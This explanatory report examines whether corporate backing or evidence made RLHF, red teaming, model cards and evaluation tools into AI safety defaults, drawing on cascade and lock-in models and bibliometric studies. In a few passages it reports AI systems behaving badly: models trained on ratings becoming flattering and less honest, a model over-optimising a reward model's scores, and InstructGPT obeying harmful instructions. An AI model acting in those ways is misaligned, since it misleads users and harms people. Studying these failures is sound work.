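# Corporate sponsorship and the spread of AI safety techniques

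## What is an industry default in AI safety, and what can make one?

AI safety techniques are methods for keeping AI systems from doing harm, or for finding out beforehand what harm they might do. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, routinely use a fairly small number of these techniques. Many others are little used outside the papers that introduced them. Large companies invented or promoted several of the techniques that caught on, so one hypothesis is that corporate backing determines which techniques spread, largely regardless of how well they work. Several cases count against this hypothesis. The techniques that spread may instead have had better evidence behind them, made products better, cost less, come with working code, or met a legal requirement.

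### Four families of technique

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern version in 2017. RLHF has several variants and is part of post-training, which is all the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text.

Red teaming means trying to make a model behave badly to find its faults. The practice is much older than language models and comes from military exercises and computer security. DeepMind and Anthropic were early sponsors of its use on language models, and each published a large study in 2022.

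A model card is a short, structured document that describes a model's intended use, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and several co-workers, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in 2018. Companies that train the most capable models now publish a longer safety report, the system card, with each major release.

Evaluation tools include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and evaluation harnesses, which are programs that run many benchmarks on many models in the same way. Some early sponsors of these tools were not large companies. EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers, wrote a widely used general harness, and the British government's AI Security Institute released another, Inspect, in 2024.

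### Default, sponsor, evidence

An industry default is a technique that developers use, or that others expect them to use, unless they give a reason not to. For example, a lab that releases a major model without any safety report can expect to be asked why, but nobody asks a lab why it didn't use some training method from a conference paper. A practice may become expected before most developers do it well.

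A sponsor is an organisation that develops, funds, publicises or maintains a technique. Different organisations may do these jobs for the same technique, and some jobs take much more work than others. A company can publicise a method with a single product launch, while maintaining software takes years.

Evidence of effectiveness is a comparison showing that a technique reduces a stated harm or error more than an alternative does. A company can have excellent evidence in favour of a technique without having evidence of this kind. Suppose that, after a new round of training, testers prefer a chatbot's new answers to its old ones 70% of the time. The company has good reason to keep the training, but it still doesn't know whether the chatbot gives fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, or whether a simple filter would have removed more of them. Sometimes the same change improves both the product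 and its safety. A model that follows instructions reliably, for example, is easier to sell and probably easier to keep within rules. But people may also rate a flattering answer above an accurate one, in which case training on their ratings improves the product's scores and makes the model less honest.

Each family of techniques needs a different comparison. Red teaming works if it finds more serious faults per hour than another search method, or if models do less harm after it. A model card works if its readers make fewer mistakes about where to use the model than readers of another kind of document. An evaluation tool works if its scores predict a model's behaviour after release better than another tool's scores do.

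### Copying when the evidence is private

A technique may become the default because labs compared the options and chose the best one, which is the explanation most flattering to the industry. If they did this publicly, there should be comparisons dated before the technique became widespread. But a lab can keep its test results private, and then other labs see only which technique it chose.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modeled what happens when people reason from one another's choices in this way. An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for a newcomer to copy earlier decisions regardless of their own information. Cascades occur in the model even though nobody in it values conformity for its own sake.

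In a simple model, four labs, A, B, C and D, decide in that order whether to adopt a technique that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each lab runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three. Each sees the earlier labs' choices but not their test results, and an undecided lab tosses a coin.

Lab A has only its own test result and follows it. If A adopts the technique, lab B can infer that A's result was good. If B's result is also good, B adopts; if it is bad, the two results cancel out and B tosses a coin. If B adopts too, lab C sees two adoptions. The chance of this is 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9 for a good technique and 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9 for a bad one.

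Suppose C's own test result is "bad". A good technique gets that result with probability 1/3 and a bad one with probability 2/3. Multiplying through gives a weight of 5/27 to the technique being good and 4/27 to it being bad, so C still puts the chance that it is good at 5/9, and adopts it. Lab D can work out that C would have adopted the technique either way, so it learns nothing from C's choice. D is therefore in the same position as C and adopts too, as does every lab after it.

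So there is a 2/9 chance that the first two labs adopt a bad technique and all the others follow. If A and B disagree, the process starts again with C, and in the long run a bad technique becomes universal with probability 2/7, or about 29%. A single lab relying on its own test would be wrong 33% of the time. A hundred labs deciding in turn do barely better because nearly all of their test results go unused. If eleven labs published their results and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 12% of the time.

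Prestige matters in this model when one lab has a better test than the others. Suppose A's test is right 70% of the time and the other labs' tests are right two times in three. If A adopts the technique and B gets a "bad" result, B puts the chance that the technique is good at 7/13. That is above one half, so B defers to A, and so does every lab after it. Bikhchandani and colleagues call an individual in A's position a fashion leader. They show that later adopters would be better off if the leader were slightly less accurate than everyone else, since B would then decide for itself and add some information. They also concede in a footnote that total deference to one leader is "often unrealistic", and that disproportionate influence is the more sensible prediction. They advise anyone who wants an innovation to spread to persuade the leaders early.

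How well this model describes AI labs depends on what the labs can see. If a paper gives full results, other labs can judge the technique from those results and don't have to infer how well it works from someone else's choice to use it. The model's assumption that labs see only others' choices is about right when a company announces only that it used a technique.

Cascades are also fragile, which helps in recognising them. Suppose someone publishes the result of a test that is right only six times in ten, less often than any lab's private test, and the result is "bad". A lab whose own test also gave "bad" now puts the chance that the technique is good at 5/11, and rejects it. It makes no difference whether two labs or two hundred adopted before, because adoptions after the first two carried no information. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer a possible real case from a village in New Mexico,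 where a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. The growers had good evidence on yield before they had any on taste, much as a developer may know what a technique does for a product long before knowing what it does for safety.

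### Network effects and lock-in

A technique can also become more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call a network effect. Copying others is then sensible even for someone with perfect information. A team that uses the same evaluation harness as everyone else can compare its scores with theirs, use fixes that others have written, and hire people who already know the software.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that under such conditions early chance events can commit a market to a technology that is not necessarily the efficient one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies will not easily shift it. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes the mechanism as a random walk between two points of no return. A small example of this kind shows the effect of a head start. Suppose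 there are two harnesses, X and Y. Half of all teams prefer X and half prefer Y, and each team's preference is worth as much to it as three and a half additional users. Teams arrive in random order. Once X is four users ahead, even teams that prefer Y will choose X, so Y never gets another user. If the harnesses start level, each wins half the time. If X's sponsor signs up two users before anyone else chooses, X wins three times in four, and this calculation does not depend on which harness gives more accurate results.

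The usual examples of lock-in are the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video recorder. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes both as inferior technologies that won, but it gives no measurements, and economists have long disputed the keyboard case. Similarly, if everyone uses the same AI safety technique, that doesn't show lock-in to a worse technique unless someone has shown that an alternative was better.

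*Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) found that when neither of two technologies has a sponsor, the one that is better today will probably dominate. When only one has a sponsor, that one has an advantage and may win even if it is inferior. This is close to the claim about large companies, but the sponsor in the paper holds property rights in the technology and invests in promoting it for that reason. Nobody needs a licence to train a model on human preferences or to write a model card, so a company that promotes such a technique must have other reasons, and perhaps weaker ones. The theory also applies better to some families of techniques than to others. Harnesses and document formats gain a lot from common use, whereas a red team finds much the same faults however many other companies have red teams.

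### Why organisations grow alike

In sociology, *The Iron Cage Revisited: Institutional Isomorphism and Collective Rationality in Organizational Fields* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) described three processes that make organisations in a field resemble one another. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others that an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to imitate others when they are uncertain. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods and carry them from one employer to the next.

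*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes all three at work at WNET, New York's public television station. The Reagan administration had cut the government funding WNET relied on, and the station could not risk upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants proposed replacing its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and WNET ended up looking like any other broadcaster. The account does not address whether the new structure made better television.

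*The Iron Cage Revisited* (Powell, 2023), a lecture given forty years after the paper, restated the argument with a condition. Where competition is fierce and selects organisations on performance, competition alone makes them more alike. Elsewhere, the three social pressures do so, and imitation is especially strong when success is "ambiguous or unpredictable". Post-training has a fairly quick measure of success, since users and customers notice a worse chatbot. Safety mostly lacks one, because a year without a disaster may mean that a company's red teaming was good, or that nothing was going to happen anyway. On this theory, imitation should explain more about red teaming and model cards than about RLHF.

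Powell also noted that the original theory does not adequately explain how established practices die out, and that it omits some mechanisms, including championing a practice and convening the meetings that set an agenda. Those two mechanisms roughly describe what a corporate sponsor does, so the sponsorship hypothesis fills a gap in the theory more than it competes with it.

### Pressure and inconvenience

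A simple model of a single lab's decision covers the remaining factors, which are low cost, commercial value and law. In this model, the lab uses a safety technique when the pressure to do so exceeds the inconvenience. Pressure can come from the lab's leaders, employees, customers or regulators. Inconvenience includes much more than expense. A technique may need software unlike what the lab already runs, have many components, or require work that machine learning researchers dislike, such as managing people who label data. It may also require an independent red team whose objections could delay a release.

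A lab might not adopt a good technique because it doesn't care, or because it cares somewhat but finds the technique too much trouble. The technique may also make the model so much worse or so much more expensive that even strong pressure wouldn't get the lab to adopt it. Releasing code makes a technique easier to adopt, but it doesn't make an indifferent lab care.

The model doesn't quantify pressure or inconvenience, so it can fit almost any outcome after the fact. It is more useful for identifying where a sponsor can act. Publicity increases the pressure on other labs to adopt a technique, and free, well-maintained code makes adoption less inconvenient. Commercial value can make pressure unnecessary, which may be why labs adopted RLHF even though it requires the kind of work with human labellers that researchers tend to avoid. In this model, evidence that a technique works matters only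 if it persuades someone who can apply pressure to do so.

### What practitioners say

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI products. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development.

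Practitioners described four things that could persuade their teams or managers to support safety work: less laborious methods, benefits to long-term profit and reputation, demand from customers and users, and compliance with regulations, including those not yet in force. For example, teams that wanted to make their models' decisions explainable got more backing once customers visibly asked for it. Proof that a practice reduces harm was not among the four. This may suggest that such proof has little influence on which practices teams adopt, but it doesn't establish that, because the four are arguments for doing safety work at all, and a team that has won support may still choose its tools on the evidence.

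The review's evidence on sponsorship is mixed. Microsoft, IBM and Google released Fairlearn, AIF360 and the What-If Tool respectively, all free software for checking or probing models. Studies from before 2022 consistently found that practitioners had little familiarity with such toolkits, so the backing of three of the world's largest technology companies was not enough to make them routine in those early years. Studies since 2023 describe regular use. The cause of the change is hard to isolate, because awareness of the subject, specialised jobs and the prospect of regulation all grew over the same period, but the tools that practitioners eventually adopted did have large sponsors. Bughin's 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives found that organisations also struggled to apply the guidelines that major technology companies publish, largely because the guidelines did not correspond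 to particular stages of development.

Wide adoption of a technique also doesn't guarantee that it works. Balayn and colleagues reported in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the results to argue that a model was fair. Legal pressure can also produce a default that protects nobody. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up the committees and documents that a regulator expects but keeps building products as before.

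The review is better evidence about motives than about the most advanced models. Most of the studies rely on interviews, and only two include controlled experiments. Most are about older predictive systems rather than generative AI, and Deng and colleagues leave labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic to future research. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sponsors Fairlearn.

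### Four tests

Once everyone uses a technique, it is hard to tell whether it spread through evidence, imitation or a company's money. Its history before that point is more informative, and there are four questions to ask about it.

1. Did comparative evidence precede adoption? The dates matter here, and so does the kind of evidence. A study showing that users prefer the resulting product supports the commercial explanation. A study that appears after most labs have adopted the technique may justify their choice but cannot have caused it, unless the labs had seen similar results in private.

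2. Did equally backed rivals fail? If a company put similar effort into two techniques and only one spread, backing was not enough, and something else about the winner made the difference. "Equally" is hard to establish, because companies seldom publish what they spend on a technique.

3. Did unsponsored techniques succeed? One that became a default with no large company behind it shows that such backing is not necessary. The sponsor might still be a university, a charity or a government, so it is worth asking who paid for the upkeep.

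4. Did sponsorship come before popularity or after it? A company that starts funding a tool its engineers already use is following the crowd, although its money may keep the tool in place afterwards. Even sponsorship that came early can mislead. If a lab tried five methods internally and promoted the one that did best, its backing and the technique's merit arrived together, and outsiders who copied the lab were relying on evidence they had never seen.

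## How much of the field's research and testing comes from large companies?

Companies build nearly all of the largest AI models and help write more than a third of AI research papers. A small group of institutions introduced the datasets that researchers use most, but several of these are universities. These shares matter to the sponsorship hypothesis because a company can easily make a technique widely known if many researchers read its papers and build on its models. They can't settle whether the hypothesis is true, since a company may publicise many techniques and see only a few adopted.

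### Papers

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published the best-known count in *Science* in 2023. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, an announcement from the research centre where two of them worked, summarises their argument that companies increasingly dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, the three main ingredients of AI research. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies' share of the ten largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Across twenty benchmarks, companies working alone or with universities held the top score 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% from 2020.

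Those figures stop before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, covered about 127,000 AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2021 to 2025. They used a language model to label each paper as academic, industry or mixed, based on its authors' affiliations. Among the papers it could label, 38% had company authors in 2021 and 35% in 2025. The model could not label about a third of the papers. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these by hand for each year and found company authors on about 30% of the 2021 sample and 38% of the 2025 sample. Including the unlabelled papers at those rates gives a share of about 36% in both years, so the apparent fall may come entirely from missing data.

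The share of papers with a company author did fall at five leading conferences, after peaking between 2018 and 2021. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 56,800 papers from these conferences between 2014 and 2024. Its affiliation labels are probably more reliable, because the language model that assigned them had the full text of each paper, and its labels matched those of human readers in 96% of 160 test cases.

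In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and their co-workers counted funding instead of employment, searching the acknowledgements of 49,800 papers from ten conferences for companies named as funders. The share of papers naming a company rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. These percentages are much lower than the others, presumably because a company's own researchers seldom list their salaries as a grant. Not every count is falling. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the proportion of papers with company collaborators has risen in most subfields, including a slight rise in research on language between 2020 and 2024.

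On balance, companies' share of published papers seems to have stopped growing around 2020, but that doesn't mean they do less research. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that large companies may be moving to their own publication channels, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that they may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. If so, counts of papers increasingly miss the research most relevant to this report. A lab that announces a training method in a blog post with few details doesn't change these percentages, but it may still influence every other lab. Secrecy also brings the field closer to the conditions for an information cascade.

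### Citations

Companies account for a larger share of citations than of papers. Gnewuch and Ruas found that between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities. The companies published fewer papers on generative AI, but after adjustment for topic, a company paper had roughly a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with at most 2% for a university paper. The companies' lead in total citations was even larger for papers on safety and reliability, mainly because of their work on alignment and on testing models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had a wide impact with only 64 and 62 papers respectively, adjusted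 for co-authorship.

This is the best evidence in these counts that a few companies have the attention they would need to set safety defaults, but it is much weaker evidence that they get the attention because of their size. Their papers may be better. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists a 2024 study in which Liang and co-workers found that papers from industry teams were more likely to be disruptive and proposed more record-setting models. But setting records takes computing power, which companies have in abundance, and researchers may cite a paper because they use the product it describes. Citation counts alone can't separate merit from fame. That would take a measure of quality that does not depend on fame, such as scores from reviewers who don't know who wrote the paper.

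### Reliance on companies' models

In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues measured how much researchers depend on things companies make. They randomly selected 100 of the 829 papers at EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. For each paper, they recorded the datasets it used, the earlier results it tried to beat, and the pre-trained models it started from. If a model was built on an older one, they traced it back to the original. They then classified every cited work by its authors' employers, counting it as industry if at least one author worked for a company.

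Of the 100 papers, 87 used at least one pre-trained model, and companies had made nearly all of those models. By 2022, most of the recorded citations in every category were to industry work. Industry papers made up 13.3% of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, that year. Aitken and colleagues concluded that researchers relied on industry work at least three times as much as one would expect from that share.

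The comparison probably exaggerates the excess. The Anthology covers the whole field, whereas 44 of the 100 sampled papers had an author from a company. If 44% is the normal share at a leading conference, citing industry work a little over half the time is not so surprising. The share also depends on how papers are classified, and it fell to 23% when Aitken and colleagues classified each paper by the majority of its authors.

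The study also offers a rough comparison of quality. Many of the papers claimed to beat the previous best result on some benchmark. Measured as a percentage of the old score, the average gain in industry papers was more than twice that in academic papers. Measured in points, the gains were nearly identical. The same gain in points is a larger percentage of a lower score, so going from 2 points to 4 is a gain of 100%, while going from 80 to 82 is a gain of 2.5%. Companies may therefore have worked more on new problems, where old scores are low, without being any better at improving the scores.

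"Capture" means that companies have changed which questions researchers ask or how they report the answers. Aitken and colleagues say they have not proved capture, because nobody can observe what the field would have studied without company models. Researchers can also use a company's model without using its safety techniques. For example, a university team can download a model from Google and train it with a method from Stanford.

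### Datasets

Universities look much stronger in the history of datasets. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) tracked dataset use from 2015 to 2020 through Papers With Code, an online catalogue that its users and Facebook AI Research maintained. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google Research.

Koch and colleagues first measured how unevenly researchers working on a given task, such as recognising faces, spread their attention over the available datasets. They used the Gini coefficient, a measure economists apply to income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if they use one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each, the coefficient is 0.60, after the correction for small samples that the study applied. The median for a task in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for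 the size and age of each task, the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the five years, although it rose less in NLP.

They then credited each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it. This part of the study covered 43,140 uses of 1,933 datasets in 26,535 papers. Twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses, and the Gini coefficient for institutions rose above 0.80.

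But not all twelve were companies. In a looser version of the analysis, with 78,289 uses, nine institutions accounted for more than half: in order, Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, AT&T, the Max Planck institutes, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Google, New York University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Only Microsoft, AT&T and Google are companies. Researchers at Princeton built ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition. A dataset could evidently become a default without a large company's backing, at least before language models became so expensive to train and test.

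Concentration on a few datasets also has benefits. Koch and colleagues point out that rich institutions can pay to collect and label data that everyone then uses, which makes it cheaper for others to take part. A shared test lets researchers compare methods quickly, without waiting for reviewers to argue over whose evidence counts. Some concentration is also needed to find out whether a test is any good, since a dataset that only its creators use gets little scrutiny. These gains, which drive network effects, can be worth having even when the shared dataset is not the best one.

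The drawback is that the creators' priorities spread along with the data. Four of the eight datasets most used in face recognition research were funded exclusively by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. Microsoft withdrew one of them, MS-Celeb-1M, after a privacy controversy, but many researchers had already used it.

### A score for benchmark authority

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, asked who influences the testing of language models. They took their benchmarks from a public registry kept by the company Evidently AI. The registry had 248 entries, and 134 met their requirements for open data, code and documentation.

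Each benchmark gets an authority score, log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars), where stars are programmers' bookmarks of a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The logarithm keeps a few famous benchmarks from outweighing all the others. A benchmark with 1,000 citations and 1,000 stars scores 6.91 + 1.73 = 8.64. With 10,000 citations and the same number of stars, it would score 10.94, only 27% more.

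Cebrian and colleagues then divide each benchmark's score equally among the institutions that made it. If two institutions made the first benchmark, each gets 4.32. They add up each institution's shares and report that, of the 424 institutions, the top one holds 31% of all authority, the second 9.4% and the third 8.3%, about 49% in total. By contrast, the most prolific model maker produced only 17% of the models in a separate dataset. They conclude that influence over testing is more concentrated than model production.

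The shares Cebrian and colleagues report are inconsistent with their Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal holders. A share of 31% contributes 0.31² = 0.096, and the next two shares bring the total to 0.112, so the index must be at least that high. Yet the paper gives it as 0.042 in one place and 0.020 in another. No institution can hold more than about 20% of authority if the index is 0.042, or about 14% if it is 0.020. The lower limit is less than the largest model maker's 17%, so if 0.020 is right, the contrast between testing and model-making disappears.

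The Gini coefficients conflict too. The main text gives 0.89 for institutions, but the baseline in the robustness checks is 0.675. A chart of benchmarks by country has a coefficient of 0.889, so the main text may have reported the country figure for institutions by mistake. Even 0.675 indicates considerable inequality, and it falls only to 0.578 under the strongest adjustment for the longer time older benchmarks have had to collect citations. These figures support the claim that benchmark authority is concentrated, but the claim that three institutions hold half of it is unreliable.

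The 31% figure is also hard to believe because it is equivalent to sole credit for about 41 average benchmarks out of 134, and institutions often share credit.

Another weakness is how Cebrian and colleagues identified institutions. For each author, they gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the title and year of the paper and asked for the author's main affiliation at the time. The model had to recall or guess the affiliation, which is much harder for a little-known author, whereas in the study by Coakley and colleagues the model read it from the page. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that wrong affiliations could change their measures of concentration.

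Such mistakes could greatly affect the result for Google, which ranks first on a different measure, the number of links in a network of benchmarks, authors and institutions. Google has about 420 links, Microsoft about 150 and Stanford about 125. The benchmark with the most links, about 450, is BIG-bench, a collection of tasks that Google researchers organised and hundreds of people from many institutions helped to write. The next benchmark has only 70. If the language model placed even 225 BIG-bench authors at Google, whether correctly or because it associates the project with the company, more than half of Google's links come from one paper. Google's rank would then reflect the length of an author list more than the company's general influence over testing. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, paid for part of the study but had no role in the design or analysis.

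The score also has little to do with safety specifically. Only 13 of the 134 benchmarks target bias or fairness, and 4 target toxic language. Citations and stars show that people have noticed a benchmark, but not that they rely on it, so the score doesn't measure whether companies act on the results.

### Would more benchmarks spread the influence?

Cebrian and colleagues built a simulation to see what might make influence less concentrated. At each step, an evaluator arrives and usually picks an existing benchmark, but occasionally publishes a new one. Her chance of picking a given benchmark is proportional to its authority raised to the power 1.5, multiplied by a penalty for overuse.

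Suppose one benchmark has twice the authority of another and neither has a penalty. The first has a weight of 2^1.5 = 2.83 and the other has a weight of 1, so the evaluator picks the first 2.83/3.83 = 74% of the time. If the odds were proportional to authority, she would pick it 67% of the time. Picking it adds to its authority, which makes the next evaluator more likely to pick it too.

The penalty has the opposite effect. Each use of a benchmark adds one point to its debt, which slowly shrinks while other benchmarks are in use. At the simulation's harshest setting, each point of debt cuts a benchmark's weight by about 5%, so the stronger benchmark in the example loses its advantage once its debt exceeds the weaker one's by 21 points.

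Cebrian and colleagues ran the simulation for 10,000 steps at many settings. When almost no new benchmarks appeared, one benchmark dominated no matter how harsh the penalty was. When at least about one new benchmark appeared every 10,000 steps, the Herfindahl index fell below 0.2, and the strength of the penalty made little difference. They conclude that new benchmarks lower concentration more than penalties do.

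Going by the formula, penalties seem to matter more than this implies. Suppose a benchmark has been the only one available for 1,000 steps when a new one arrives with an authority of 1. Without a penalty on the older benchmark, the new one has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of being picked. With a penalty a fifth as strong as the harshest setting, its chance is 41%. A new benchmark therefore has a realistic chance only if the older one incurs some penalty, but a mild penalty is enough, and a harsher one adds little. In practice, a new safety test would be unlikely to displace a famous one until evaluators came to distrust the famous one's scores.

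Real data only weakly support the idea of relying on new entrants. New benchmarks have appeared much faster since 2021, but Cebrian and colleagues could not detect a statistically significant fall in concentration. Koch and colleagues saw something similar in the earlier period. In more than half of the tasks they studied, at least 62.5% of the datasets in use had been created for that task, yet researchers used these datasets less than the ones borrowed from other tasks. Koch and colleagues doubt that encouraging people to make more datasets would be enough, and they recommend substantial funding to help institutions with fewer resources make good ones.

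## Did RLHF become standard because it worked or because ChatGPT used it?

RLHF's spread looks more like the result of a single product than any other technique's does, but OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had all used RLHF before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI had also already published good evidence that it made models more helpful, though the evidence that it made them safer was much thinner. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it said it had trained the chatbot with RLHF. About a year later, a developer that skipped training on preferences could hardly expect to release a competitive model.

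### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version of RLHF that became standard. The OpenAI researchers started with GPT-3, a large language model trained only to predict text from the internet. GPT-3 often continued a request instead of answering it. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories. The researchers turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three stages.

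First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and they did this for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate language model that gives any answer a numerical score. The training breaks each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 of them. It relates the scores to people's choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

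P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

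The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model that chases its scores without restraint often ends up writing nonsense. OpenAI therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model. PPO tries to maximise the average value of

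r(x, y) − β log [ p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ]

where x is a prompt, y is an answer, p is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, p₀ is the probability that the supervised model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the supervised model gives a curt answer 90% of the time and a helpful one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the helpful answer 1 point higher. A model that maximised this objective would multiply the odds of the helpful answer by e^(1/β). It would give the helpful answer 23% of the time with β = 1, and 86% of the time with β = 0.25. A lower β makes the reward model's scores affect the answers more, which helps if the reward model is good and does damage if it is bad.

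OpenAI also mixed some ordinary text prediction into the training, because RLHF on its own had made the models worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an "alignment tax" and warned that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption". They considered RLHF's tax low. The reinforcement learning for the largest model also needed less than 2% of the computing power used in GPT-3's original training.

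### Five years before ChatGPT

Learning from human ratings is older than OpenAI. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it to systems such as TAMER, in which people scored a program's actions as it learned a task. In the 2017 study that launched the modern version, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and his colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a program playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which they liked better.

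Christiano later recalled that most machine learning researchers he had talked to before 2017, and many people working on AI safety, thought training AI systems on expensive human judgements was impractical. He considered using simulated feedback for the study, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would make it more convincing. Christiano saw RLHF as a first step towards methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. He also tried it on language models in 2017, but the results were too poor to justify a larger attempt.

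OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and in 2020 it used the method to train models that summarise text. InstructGPT followed in March 2022. That year DeepMind used RLHF for GopherCite, which backs up its answers with quotations, and for the dialogue system Sparrow. Anthropic also used it that year to train the assistant that led to Claude.

Three leading labs had taken up RLHF before ChatGPT could influence them, but they did not decide independently. DeepMind had co-sponsored the 2017 study, and it later hired Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for RLHF on language models. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Much of the early spread therefore came from people who brought a method they already knew to a new employer, one of the processes that DiMaggio and Powell described. An information cascade is a poor model of this because these researchers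 had seen the results for themselves.

### What OpenAI had shown by 2022

In OpenAI's main test of InstructGPT, contractors compared answers from two models and chose the better one. The table shows how often they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to versions of GPT-3 of the same size. These models each have 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Opponent | InstructGPT preferred |
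|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt containing examples | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning only | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, Google's collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

Contractors also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3, although the 85% figure is not from that comparison. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the models had not simply learned the tastes of the people who trained them.

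The comparison between InstructGPT and the supervised model is the most informative about RLHF, because only InstructGPT went on to reinforcement learning. But InstructGPT also learned from thousands of rankings that the supervised model did not have. A company with a fixed budget would want to know whether spending the same effort on writing more examples would have worked as well.

InstructGPT's better results than FLAN are evidence against a simple version of the sponsorship hypothesis, since Google, which developed FLAN, was much larger than OpenAI. But the test suited InstructGPT because the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted the model to write or brainstorm, while FLAN and T0 focused more on tasks that a computer can score.

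The safety results were mixed. On tasks based on a given text, such as summarising it, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The size of the gain is less clear on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in the introduction to the first version of their paper that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but they called the improvement small in their results section. In the conference version, they wrote only that it did so "more often". The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

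InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. Without that instruction, it was no better. When researchers asked for toxic text, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's, presumably because it followed instructions better. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

These results are less surprising given that OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. InstructGPT usually obeyed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps its greatest limitation.

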